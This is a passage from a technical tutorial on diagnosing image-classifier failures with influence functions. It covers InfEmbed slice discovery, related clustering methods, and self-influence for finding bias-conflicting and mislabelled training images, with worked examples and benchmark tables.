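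Having good suspicions to check is therefore important. The developers Nguyen and colleagues studied wanted explanations that follow their own hunches when debugging, and ranked images work best when there is a hunch to check. Hunches can come from people who know how the images were made, or from records such as the hospital, scanner or photographer. If the suspected signal is easy to add to an image, the spurious score is a more direct test than any ranking, and influence scores can then show which training images led the classifier to rely on the signal. When nobody has a hunch, clustering the mistakes by the training images that influenced them at least gives people groups of images to compare.

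## Clustering mistakes that share a cause in the training data

Slice discovery is the search for groups of test images, called slices, on which a classifier performs badly. Unlike comparing accuracy across known groups, it doesn't require labels for the attribute that causes trouble. A good method finds slices that have low accuracy and are coherent, which for Wang and colleagues means that the mistakes in a slice are "wrong for the same reason".

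A classifier that detects hip fractures in X-rays may fail on some images because it learned to rely on traces left by one hospital's scanner, and on others because the training data contained few similar patients. A slice that mixed these failures would have low accuracy but wouldn't show how to fix the classifier.

InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, groups mistakes together when the same training images helped and harmed the model's predictions on them. Most other methods group mistakes when a network represents the misclassified images similarly.

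### From influence scores to influence embeddings

For a test image z, InfEmbed starts from the list of influence scores of all n training images,

E(z) = [s(z′₁, z), …, s(z′ₙ, z)].

Wang and colleagues call this the image's influence explanation. It has 4,795 entries for Waterbirds and about 1.2 million for ImageNet, so clustering these explanations directly is slow.

The Arnoldi method shortens the list. It supplies a matrix M, whose columns are the steepest directions of the training loss, and a diagonal matrix Λ of their curvatures. The influence embedding is

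μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z, θ̂),

and the dot product μ(z′)ᵀμ(z) gives the approximate influence score of z′ on z. Wang and colleagues use 500 Arnoldi steps and keep 100 directions, so each image has 100 numbers.

Clustering the short vectors works as a substitute for clustering the long ones because of a simple bound. Take two test images a and b, and let d = μ(a) − μ(b). Their scores from training image i differ by μ(z′ᵢ)ᵀd, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of this is at most |μ(z′ᵢ)|² × |d|². Adding up over the training set gives

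|E(a) − E(b)|² ≤ C × |μ(a) − μ(b)|², where C = Σᵢ |μ(z′ᵢ)|².

C is the same for every pair of test images, so if the embeddings in a slice lie close together, the full lists of scores must also be similar. Two images with distant embeddings can still have similar scores if they differ only in a direction that hardly any training image shares.

The exact distance between the full lists, dᵀSd, is also easy to compute, because S = Σᵢ μ(z′ᵢ)μ(z′ᵢ)ᵀ has only 100 rows and columns. Multiplying every embedding by the square root of S before clustering would reproduce these distances. If the Hessian equals the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training images, S is n times the identity matrix, and this step doesn't change the clusters.

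### Forming the slices

InfEmbed clusters the embeddings of the test images with K-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Wang and colleagues found that rescaling the centres to the same length in each round helped, perhaps because it limits the effect of outliers.

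The user has to choose K, and there is usually no obvious value. A second version, InfEmbed-Rule, asks for an accuracy threshold and a minimum size instead. It starts with the whole test set and applies these steps:

1. If the group's accuracy is at or below the threshold and it has at least the minimum number of images, return it as a slice.
2. If the group is smaller than the minimum, discard it.
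3. Otherwise, split it with K-means into a few parts (Wang and colleagues use three) and apply the same steps to each part.

To explain a slice, Wang and colleagues look at its opponents, the training images that most increase its total loss. They sum the embeddings of the slice's images to get a vector v, then list the training images z′ for which vᵀμ(z′) is most negative.

### A worked example in two dimensions

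In this invented example, a bird classifier mistakes waterbirds for landbirds for two reasons. It misclassifies waterbirds on land because of the scenery, and it misclassifies some gulls on water because the training set contains mislabeled gulls.

| Test image | Prediction | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | Landbird (wrong) | (4, 1) |
| Waterbird on land | Landbird (wrong) | (4, 0) |
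| Gull on water | Landbird (wrong) | (0, 3) |
| Gull on water | Landbird (wrong) | (1, 3) |
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird (right) | (0.2, 0) |
| Landbird on land | Landbird (right) | (0, 0.2) |

All four mistakes have the same true label and the same prediction, so a table of confused classes would group them together. K-means with three clusters separates them. If it starts from the first, third and fifth images, each remaining image joins the nearest of these, and the centres move to (4, 0.5), (0.5, 3) and (0.1, 0.1). No image then changes cluster, so the algorithm stops.

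InfEmbed-Rule finds the same slices with a threshold of 25% accuracy, a minimum of two images and two parts per split. The whole set has 33% accuracy, which is above the threshold, so the method splits it. The best split separates the waterbirds on land, with 0% accuracy, from the other four images, with 50% accuracy. Splitting those four separates the gulls from the correct predictions. With a threshold of 40%, the method would have returned all six images as one slice, so the threshold should be well below the overall accuracy.

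The next table shows the total influence of four training images on each slice, and on all four mistakes together.

| Training image | Embedding | Waterbirds on land | Gulls on water | All four mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (2, 0) | +16 | +2 | +18 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, 0) | −8 | −1 | −9 |
| Waterbird on water | (−0.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | +2.5 | −1 |
| Gull labelled "landbird" | (0, −2) | −2 | −12 | −14 |

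The training images that most increase the loss on the waterbirds on land are the two with the usual scenery, which suggests a spurious correlation. For the gulls, it is the mislabelled gull, and correcting its label should fix those mistakes. When the two groups of mistakes are pooled, the waterbird on water looks almost harmless because its help to the gulls cancels most of its harm to the waterbirds on land.

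### What ends up in the same slice

For last-layer gradients without the Hessian, the similarity of two images is the error factor (y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) times the product of their features. When the network is confidently wrong about both images, the error factor depends only on the classes involved:

| Two confident mistakes | Error factor |
|---|---|
| Same true label, same prediction | 2 |
| Same true label, different predictions | 1 |
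| Different true labels, same prediction | 1 |
| No class in common | 0 |
| The same two classes, confused in opposite directions | −2 |

Slices therefore tend to contain one or two kinds of confusion, although the algorithm does not require this. A single spurious correlation can also produce two slices. The network misclassifies both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water because of the scenery, but it confuses the classes in opposite directions, so the plain gradient product between a mistake from one group and a mistake from the other is never positive. If two slices share many opponents, they may well have the same cause.

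The slices depend partly on whether the predictions are wrong, because correct, confident predictions have small gradients and lie near the origin, while mistakes lie further out. A slice accuracy of 35% therefore doesn't mean that the classifier would get 35% of new images of that kind right. Measuring that requires describing the slice in words, collecting new images that fit the description, and testing the classifier on them.

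### Results on planted faults

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 trained models with known faults, created by making a class rare, adding a spurious correlation or corrupting the labels of a class. They compared it with Domino, a 2022 method that clusters test images by their CLIP features, true labels and predictions. They scored both methods by precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice.

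| Data | Planted fault | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Rare class | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Natural images | Spurious correlation | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Natural images | Noisy labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Rare class | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Medical images | Spurious correlation | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Medical images | Noisy labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Spurious correlations were the hardest fault for InfEmbed to find in natural images, with only five or six of the ten images belonging to the planted slice. On the benchmark's recordings of brain activity, Domino did better than InfEmbed on noisy labels (0.90 against 0.81). Wang and colleagues report that wherever InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino, its slices were also more coherent. But they measured coherence by the quantity that InfEmbed's clustering minimises, so this isn't independent evidence.

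They also ran a reduced version of SpotCheck, a benchmark of computer-drawn images in which the classifier has to detect a square. Each classifier has known blind spots, such as a particular background or object colour. InfEmbed found 91% of them, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the method that SpotCheck's designers proposed. However, 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

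InfEmbed's higher discovery rate is not firm evidence that it outperforms PlaneSpot either. Its rate was 0.91, which is 0.06 above PlaneSpot's, but the paper gives 0.09 in brackets after it. If that is a standard deviation, it is larger than the gap. Replacing K-means with DBSCAN or spectral clustering made little difference, giving discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89 respectively.

### Slices in ImageNet

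Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed-Rule on ImageNet, where nobody had planted a fault. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy and took gradients for the 8.9 million weights in its last block and final layer. They set InfEmbed-Rule to find slices of at least 25 images with at most 40% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing 954 images, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%.

The slices cover about 620 mistakes. That is about 40% of the network's mistakes if the test set has 5,000 images, as the paper states in one place, or about 4% if it has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, as the paper states in another.

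These are some of the slices, with a likely fault for each:

| True label | Usual prediction | Strongest opponents | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | Horned viper | Horned vipers | Similar classes |
| Breastplate | Cuirass | Cuirasses, one perhaps mislabelled | Similar classes, perhaps a wrong label |
| Borzoi or collie | Border collie | Border collies | Similar classes |
| Vine snake or analog clock | Various | Objects with a clock hand | A shared shape |
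| Gown | Groom | Pictures labelled "groom" that also show a gown | Two objects but one label |

The most surprising slice contains vine snakes and analog clocks. All the opponents shown had a clock hand, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network treats clock hands as similar to snakes. Another slice came from two ImageNet classes that both mean "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. The fix is to merge the classes, since changing the images would not help.

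These explanations are tentative, however, because Wang and colleagues looked for opponents among the test images, which the network had never trained on. They did this to keep the search simple, and justify it by pointing out that ImageNet's training and test images come from the same distribution. The opponents therefore show what kind of image would harm predictions on the slice, but don't identify the training images that did. Testing the clock-hand explanation would mean finding the corresponding training images, removing them and retraining.

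### Bone-age X-rays with a planted signal

Wang and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to sort hand X-rays into five age groups. They added one spurious signal from the earlier user study (a hospital tag, stripe or blur) to every training X-ray from the mid-puberty group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The network should fail on mid-puberty test X-rays because the signal it relies on is missing.

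InfEmbed-Rule returned two slices for each of the three signals. The images in the worst slice were labelled mid-puberty, and about 80% of that slice's opponents were training X-rays with the planted signal.

The slices added little here, since a table of accuracy by class would also have shown that the classifier was failing on the mid-puberty class. The opponents, the training images that harmed predictions on the mid-puberty slice, are more informative because most of them came from the mid-puberty class itself. Correctly labelled images normally help their own class, so when they harm it, a spurious correlation is a likely explanation.

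The 80% figure doesn't show that the signal made those X-rays harmful, because every mid-puberty training X-ray had it. Adding the signal to only 70% of them would give a better test. If the signal matters, X-rays with the signal should make up clearly more than 70% of the mid-puberty opponents.

### Limits of influence-based slices

InfEmbed can find only failures that occur in the test set, so test images from another hospital, camera or season are worth collecting before running the method.

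*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a method that can name concepts a classifier has learned to rely on, even if no image in the training or validation data breaks the correlation between concept and class. BEE trains a linear classifier on the features of a model such as CLIP, starting each class's weights at the embedding of the class name, and then uses the learned weights to identify these concepts. Because it diagnoses a dataset by training a new classifier on it, BEE doesn't explain the mistakes of an existing network.

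InfEmbed users must also work out which feature the opponents share, and people often miss a signal they don't already suspect. Bacha and George's heat maps, which highlight the influential part of a training image, could help if applied to the opponents.

Scores from a single network can also reflect its random seed. Embeddings from several networks can be combined by joining them end to end, because the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the networks' separate scores. Clustering the joined vectors should therefore tend to group mistakes by causes that the networks have in common. Averaging the embeddings wouldn't work because their directions don't correspond from one network to another.

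The opponents can be a mixture of different kinds of images. Choi and colleagues clustered the training images in a group by their estimated effects on the model's weights, and the clusters' contributions add up exactly to the group's total influence. For a slice of waterbirds on land, this could separate the contribution of landbirds on land from that of waterbirds on water. They also reweighted the clusters' contributions to account for the curvature of the removed images' losses, which predicted the change in test loss better than the plain sum. They checked these predictions against the proximal response function described earlier, not against retraining.

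### Clustering by image features

Most recent slice discovery doesn't use influence. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for images that have high losses and are also near neighbours of each other. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in the feature space of a pre-trained model, then choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image to maximise

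Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ.

Here Lᵢ is the loss on image i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much compactness counts. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. Because the method uses only losses, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as detecting objects in driving scenes.

On dcbench it reached a precision at 10 of 0.61 for rare classes, 0.47 for spurious correlations and 0.61 for noisy labels. Domino scored 0.53, 0.36 and 0.52 in the same experiment. These results can't be ranked against InfEmbed's, because Yu and colleagues didn't include InfEmbed and their Domino scores differ from those in the InfEmbed paper.

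In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried feature clustering on a realistic problem. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then clustered the X-rays by CLIP features and the network's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 resulting subgroups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and race.

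Some of that wider range comes from the clustering itself, which tends to group X-rays with similar predictions. In the worst subgroup, the network called nearly every X-ray positive, detecting 98% of enlarged hearts but recognising only 2% of normal ones. But the network's ability to rank X-rays by risk also varied more across the discovered subgroups than across the recorded ones, so the gaps don't come only from grouping by prediction.

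The dataset had unusually detailed records, yet seven of the 15 subgroup descriptions include the word "unknown". The subgroups also depended on which model supplied the features. With CLIP, none was associated with lung disease, but with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, four were. InfEmbed avoids this choice because it uses gradients from the classifier under study. But Bissoto and colleagues' method can assign an image to a subgroup without a label, so it can monitor a classifier in use. InfEmbed can't, because computing the gradient of the loss requires a label.

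*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also names its clusters. Its method subtracts each class's average features from the features of its images, which leaves mostly information about the surroundings. It then clusters the remaining features, puts several images from each cluster into a collage, and has a vision-language model describe the collage in five words. The same collage step could be used to describe InfEmbed's slices and, separately, their opponents.

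### Clustering by concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts, such as a bird's parts and size, and then predicts the class from them. It clusters the network's mistakes by the concept predictions most responsible for them. To name a cluster, or slice, it finds the concepts that, if altered, would most change which slice an image belongs to.

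These are the precision scores on Waterbirds for two ways of training such a network:

| Method | Concepts and classes trained in turn | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GEORGE (clusters the network's features within each class) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| K-means on the network's features | 0.11 | 0.09 |

K-means does badly on this test. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this is because the features it clusters contain no information about errors. InfEmbed also uses K-means, but it clusters influence embeddings, which do contain this information because they come from the gradient of the loss. The paper didn't test InfEmbed, so how it would score is unknown.

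CB-SLICE also had an advantage because its training data included labels for 112 bird concepts and for the background, the attribute it was supposed to discover.

Even so, CB-SLICE found a pattern in the mistakes that the group labels alone wouldn't reveal. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background can't fully explain its mistakes on the rest. One slice consisted of landbirds that the network had misclassified as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. CB-SLICE can also help identify an under-represented group. If the network predicts every concept in a slice correctly but still gets the class wrong, that combination of concepts is probably rare in the training data.

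In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) identify suspect concepts without using concept labels. They cut images into patches and break down the network's activations into a small set of recurring patterns, which serve as concepts. For each mistake, they move the activations, not the weights, a step in the direction that reduces the loss. They treat a concept as suspect if this step tends to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly predicted that class.

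On Waterbirds, the concepts with high scores mostly matched the background. On CelebA they matched gender only weakly, with no correlation above 0.4. The method needs neither training images nor group labels, so it is suitable for a downloaded network. However, it can't show which training images caused the network to rely on a concept.

Slice discovery generally shows which images a classifier gets wrong but not which cue misled it, as Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*. They instead cluster heat maps of the image regions that both the classifier and a network trained to predict a sensitive attribute rely on. This can reveal several misleading regions in one dataset, but someone has to name the attribute first.

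### Clustering by fault instead of by mistake

The closest successor to InfEmbed, *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), transposes the table of influence scores. It describes each *training* example by its influence on all the validation examples, then trains a second model to recognise the kind of fault from those scores. The second model distinguishes wrong labels, corrupted features and spurious correlations, and can assign more than one to an example.

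Different faults in the training data produce different patterns of influence scores. A mislabelled example strongly harms predictions on validation examples that resemble it but have the right label, and hardly affects the rest. An example with corrupted features has small, erratic effects on cases near the boundary between classes. An example from a small group that breaks a spurious correlation mainly affects predictions for other members of that group.

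Deng and colleagues create training data for the second model by planting known faults in a dataset. They vary the validation examples and the networks used to compute the scores, so that the model learns patterns that don't depend on one set-up. Across 11 tasks, they report a 22.61% improvement over earlier methods in the F1 score, which combines the share of faults a method finds with the share of its findings that are right. The tasks involved tables, recommendations and language models, so the results don't show how well the approach works on images.

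The label "spurious correlation" is also easy to misread in this method, because Deng and colleagues apply it to examples from the small groups, which are the bias-conflicting ones. In Waterbirds, it would mark the waterbirds on land, and a repair should give these more weight rather than delete them.

### When influence is worth the cost

The methods differ in what they need and in what they return:

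| Method | What it needs besides labelled test images | Names the shared feature? | Leads to training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfEmbed (Wang and colleagues) | The network's weights and the training data | No | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour slices (Yu and colleagues) | The network's losses and a pre-trained feature model | No | No |
| Clusters described in words (*Beyond Benchmarks*) | The network's predictions and vision-language models | Yes | No |
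| CB-SLICE (Konforti and colleagues) | Concept labels and a network trained on them | Yes | No |
| Gradient probes (Vitry and colleagues) | The network's weights | Partly, through example patches | No |

InfEmbed's main advantage is that it links each slice to the training images. Without that link, a user couldn't tell whether a slice of waterbirds on land resulted from scenery, wrong labels or a lack of examples, because the pictures in the slice would look the same in each case.

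InfEmbed spends most of its computing time on the 500 Hessian products and almost none on clustering. It then needs one gradient for every test image and, to find opponents, one for every training image. CLIP features take only a forward pass for each test image. *Clustered Influence Functions* instead reduces the computation needed to estimate the effects of many possible removals. It groups training examples with similar gradients, solves the computationally intensive equation once for each group and stores the results for later queries.

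Feature clustering is a sensible first step because it takes little compute and shows whether any failing groups have an obvious description. InfEmbed is worth running if the cause remains unclear or someone plans to change the training data. When InfEmbed splits a visually uniform slice in two, the mistakes in that slice may need different repairs. When it groups images that look unrelated, as with the snakes and clocks, their opponents are the place to look for a common cause.

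## Finding bias-conflicting images by self-influence

A training image's self-influence is its influence score on itself:

s(z, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

An image's self-influence, divided by the number of training images, estimates how much the loss on that image would rise if the classifier were trained without it. Computing self-influence requires only the network and its training set, so it can be done before anyone has found test images on which the classifier fails.

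A high score means that the classifier does as well as it does on an image mainly because it trained on that image, since the other images taught it little that applies. In the ten-image example, where the loss is half the squared error, the score is a product of two factors:

s(z, z) = error² × xᵀH⁻¹x.

| Training image | Squared error | xᵀH⁻¹x | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bias-aligned image | 0.132 | 0.751 | 0.099 |
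| The bias-conflicting image | 1.420 | 1.580 | 2.244 |

The bias-conflicting image scores 23 times as high as an aligned one. Most of the gap comes from the error. The second factor is large when few other images have the same combination of features, and here it doubles the gap. Ranking images by their training loss would leave out this second factor.

### The original use: wrong labels

Koh and Liang used self-influence to find wrong labels in a spam classification dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on the words in them. Then they simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting any flipped labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking by training loss or at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

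Self-influence is well suited to finding wrong labels because the correctly labelled examples pull the model away from them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes the model as "bending excessively to accommodate" the mislabelled ones. The results depend somewhat on the attribution method. *f-INE* (2025) gave 20% of MNIST digits wrong labels and ranked the images by self-influence. TracIn found about as many of the errors as the paper's own method, while influence functions found fewer and TRAK fewer still.

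However, randomly flipped labels are easier to find than human mistakes. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) tested a related score, which measures how much information each image adds to a model's weights. Images that people had mislabelled scored higher than correctly labelled images but lower than images with randomly flipped labels. A person may label a brown dog on grass as a deer but is unlikely to call it an airplane.

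### Why a fully trained network hides the exceptions

Bias-conflicting images also go against what the classifier has mostly learned, so Jung and colleagues tried self-influence on four biased datasets. Besides Waterbirds, they used:

- coloured MNIST, in which each digit usually has its own colour
- corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each class usually has its own kind of image damage, such as fog or snow
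- BFFHQ, a set of portraits to sort into young and old, in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men.

Jung and colleagues took as many top-ranked images as there were bias-conflicting ones and measured precision as the fraction that were bias-conflicting. Precision was mostly below 25%. On Waterbirds, it was between 17% and 20% for self-influence, training loss and gradient length. Random selection would give 5%, so the scores contain some information, but about four out of five flagged images would not be bias-conflicting.

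Their explanation is that, as training continues, the network learns some of the real features that bias-conflicting images share with the rest of their class, so these images stop standing out. On corrupted CIFAR-10, precision fell as the number of epochs grew.

A second reason is that self-influence contains the squared error, and once a network has fitted nearly all its training images, the errors left to rank are small.

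A fully trained network still responds differently to bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred every Waterbirds training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. This flagged about 70% of the images in each bias-conflicting group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar argues that the network memorised the bias-conflicting images one by one, and that predictions learned this way are easily changed. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 were bias-conflicting, a precision of 36.6%. The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, but it suggests that some trace of the bias remains after the self-influence signal fades during training.

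### Bias-conditioned self-influence

Jung and colleagues deliberately compute the scores from a network that is as biased as possible. Their procedure, bias-conditioned self-influence, has four steps:

1. Train a new ResNet-18 for five epochs with a loss called generalised cross-entropy.
2. Compute each training image's self-influence, using only the last layer for the gradients and the Hessian.
3. List the 100 highest-scoring images in each class.
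4. Do the same with two more networks, each started from different random weights, and keep only the images that appear in all three lists.

After five epochs, the network has learned the spurious feature, which is usually easier to learn, but little of the real one. Results were similar with anywhere from 3 to 11 epochs.

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced in 2018 for training with noisy labels, is

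L_q = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. Its gradient is

∇L_q = −p^q ∇log p,

which is p^q times the ordinary gradient. The factor p^q is close to 1 for images the network already gets right and small for those it gets wrong.

The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the raw score of the correct class has size 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for a hard image with p = 0.1 as for an easy one with p = 0.9. With generalised cross-entropy at q = 0.7, the hard image's slope is only about twice as large as the easy image's, and at p = 0.01 it is less than half as large. Once the network starts to rely on scenery, it gives the correct class a low probability for waterbirds on land, and those images lose most of their ability to correct it.

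*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* goes further and removes suspected bias-conflicting images from the biased network's training set, because they act as noise when the network is meant to learn the bias.

These are the precisions for single networks, before the three lists are combined. Both columns appear to come from networks trained for five epochs, so the difference between them is mainly due to the loss.

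| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Self-influence | Bias-conditioned self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| Coloured MNIST | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| Coloured MNIST | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 41.1% | 69.5% |

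The new loss helps in every row except corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, where plain self-influence is much better. Jung and colleagues don't explain why.

Keeping only the images that appear in all three networks' lists helps a lot when bias-conflicting images are rare. In that dataset, about 225 of the 45,000 training images are bias-conflicting. One network's list of 1,000 images contains about 133 of them. The intersection of three lists has about 200 images, of which 92 are bias-conflicting. Taking the intersection therefore removes about 760 other images but loses 41 bias-conflicting ones.

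On Waterbirds, 64% of the images in the final set are bias-conflicting. A list of 100 images per class is too long for this dataset. Only 56 waterbirds are on land, so at least 44 of the 100 listed waterbirds must be on water.

### Fine-tuning on the flagged images

Jung and colleagues then correct a biased classifier by training it for 100 more steps on

average loss on the flagged set + λ × average loss on a random batch of the remaining images,

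with ordinary cross-entropy and λ = 0.1. The random batch has as many images as the flagged set and keeps the classifier from forgetting the rest of the data. They update all the layers, because retraining only the last one was not enough when the bias was severe. The networks that find the images can be separate from the classifier being corrected. On Waterbirds, ResNet-18s did the finding and the classifier was a ResNet-50.

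These are the results for ordinarily trained classifiers, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | Worst-group accuracy | 68.74% | 87.64% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | Accuracy on bias-conflicting images | 53.53% | 56.00% |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | Accuracy on unbiased test set | 71.76% | 75.87% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | Accuracy on unbiased test set | 20.50% | 26.61% |
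| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | Accuracy on unbiased test set | 40.24% | 49.30% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | Accuracy on unbiased test set | 59.47% | 62.78% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 90% (no bias) | Accuracy on unbiased test set | 76.03% | 73.57% |

The 19-point gain on Waterbirds is by far the largest, and the method achieves it without group labels. But Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with ordinary training tuned using group labels, so better settings may provide part of the gain. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, the corrected classifier still misclassifies nearly three quarters of the test images.

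The data in the last row are unbiased. With ten classes and ten kinds of damage, 90% of images have a kind other than their class's usual one when class and damage are unrelated. Fine-tuning then lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, presumably because it concentrates on a small, unrepresentative set. Three other debiasing methods lost about 10 points or more on the same data. Flagging 2,000 images per class instead of 100 removes the loss (76.14%), but someone who doesn't know how biased the data are has no obvious way to choose between 100 and 2,000.

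The choice of influence method can also undo the gain. Jung and colleagues tried several on a Waterbirds classifier that another debiasing method, SelecMix, had already brought to 74.72%. Fine-tuning raised this to 89.67% with standard influence functions and 90.39% with TracIn, but lowered it to 71.08% with Arnoldi. They call Arnoldi's performance comparable, which is true only of their other test, on BFFHQ. The result fell probably because Arnoldi drops the flat directions of the loss, where rare images differ most from common ones.

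The procedure is fast. On corrupted CIFAR-10, scoring with three networks took 11.5 minutes and fine-tuning took one minute, compared with 22.6 minutes for ordinary training.

### When some flagged images have wrong labels

Jung and colleagues added no wrong labels to their datasets, but real datasets often have both bias and wrong labels. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, point out that bias-conflicting images need more weight and mislabelled ones need less. Fine-tuning on a set that mixes the two would teach the classifier the wrong labels.

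Bias-conflicting and mislabelled images can have similar self-influence scores. In the ten-image example, we can replace one of the nine aligned waterbirds with a landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" and has features (−0.5, −1). The Hessian stays the same because reversing the sign of both features doesn't change their products. After refitting, the self-influence scores are 0.20 for an aligned image, 1.96 for the bias-conflicting image and 1.66 for the mislabelled one. No threshold on these scores alone would reliably separate the last two.

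In a real dataset, mislabelled images can easily outnumber bias-conflicting ones. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, about 480 would be wrong, twice the number of bias-conflicting images. About 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how such flips affect existing remedies. AFR gives more weight to high-loss images when it retrains the last layer. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. POTER is the paper's own method. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

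| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

They did not test self-influence, but it contains the same training error that misleads the loss-based methods, so it would probably have similar trouble.

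Using an early checkpoint doesn't solve the problem either, because wrong labels are also easiest to see early in training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that after two epochs on CIFAR-10, the share of images whose predicted class differs from their label is a good estimate of the share of wrong labels. On a biased dataset, these mismatches would also include many bias-conflicting images.

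### Telling the two apart

Automatic label cleaning is risky as a first step. Ahn and Yun ran several cleaning methods on biased data with wrong labels and found that they removed nearly all the wrong labels but also many of the bias-conflicting images. When the bias-conflicting images were given 50 times their normal weight during training, the methods could remove wrong labels without discarding those images. This suggests dealing with the bias first, though the weighting itself isn't practical because it requires already knowing which images are bias-conflicting.

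Their own method finds the bias-conflicting images without looking at the labels. It trains a biased network mainly on low-loss images, then computes the entropy of its predictions for each image:

H(x) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

Entropy is low when the network is confident and high when it is uncertain. The network is confident about a landbird on land regardless of the image's label, but it tends to be uncertain about a waterbird on land because the background and the bird suggest different classes. The method samples training images in proportion to their entropy and uses a noise-tolerant loss to limit the harm from any wrong labels among them.

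On coloured MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images and 10% noisy labels, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 91.8%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with the same proportions, accuracy rose only from 25.4% to 26.1%, so entropy is not a reliable guide on harder images.

Another approach scores the scenery and the bird separately. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, argue that a single difficulty score mostly reflects the spurious feature. They train one network to rely on that feature, freeze it, and train a second to learn what the first one misses. An image's score from each network is its average loss during training. For the 100 hardest birds in Waterbirds, the second network's scores closely matched those from a network trained on the birds without backgrounds.

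They designed the scores to choose informative images, not to find wrong labels. But the two scores should also help with that, as this table suggests for images labelled "waterbird":

| Image | Difficulty of the scenery | Difficulty of the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Typical waterbird on water | Low | Low |
| Typical waterbird on land | High | Low |
| Unusual waterbird on water | Low | High |
| Landbird on water, wrong label | Low | High |
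| Unusual waterbird on land | High | High |
| Landbird on land, wrong label | High | High |

The typical waterbird on land, which needs more weight in training, now has its own pattern, but an unusual waterbird still has a pattern like that of a mislabelled landbird. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) treats mislabelled and atypical examples as separate kinds of difficulty. A classifier may need the atypical ones to recognise rare species.

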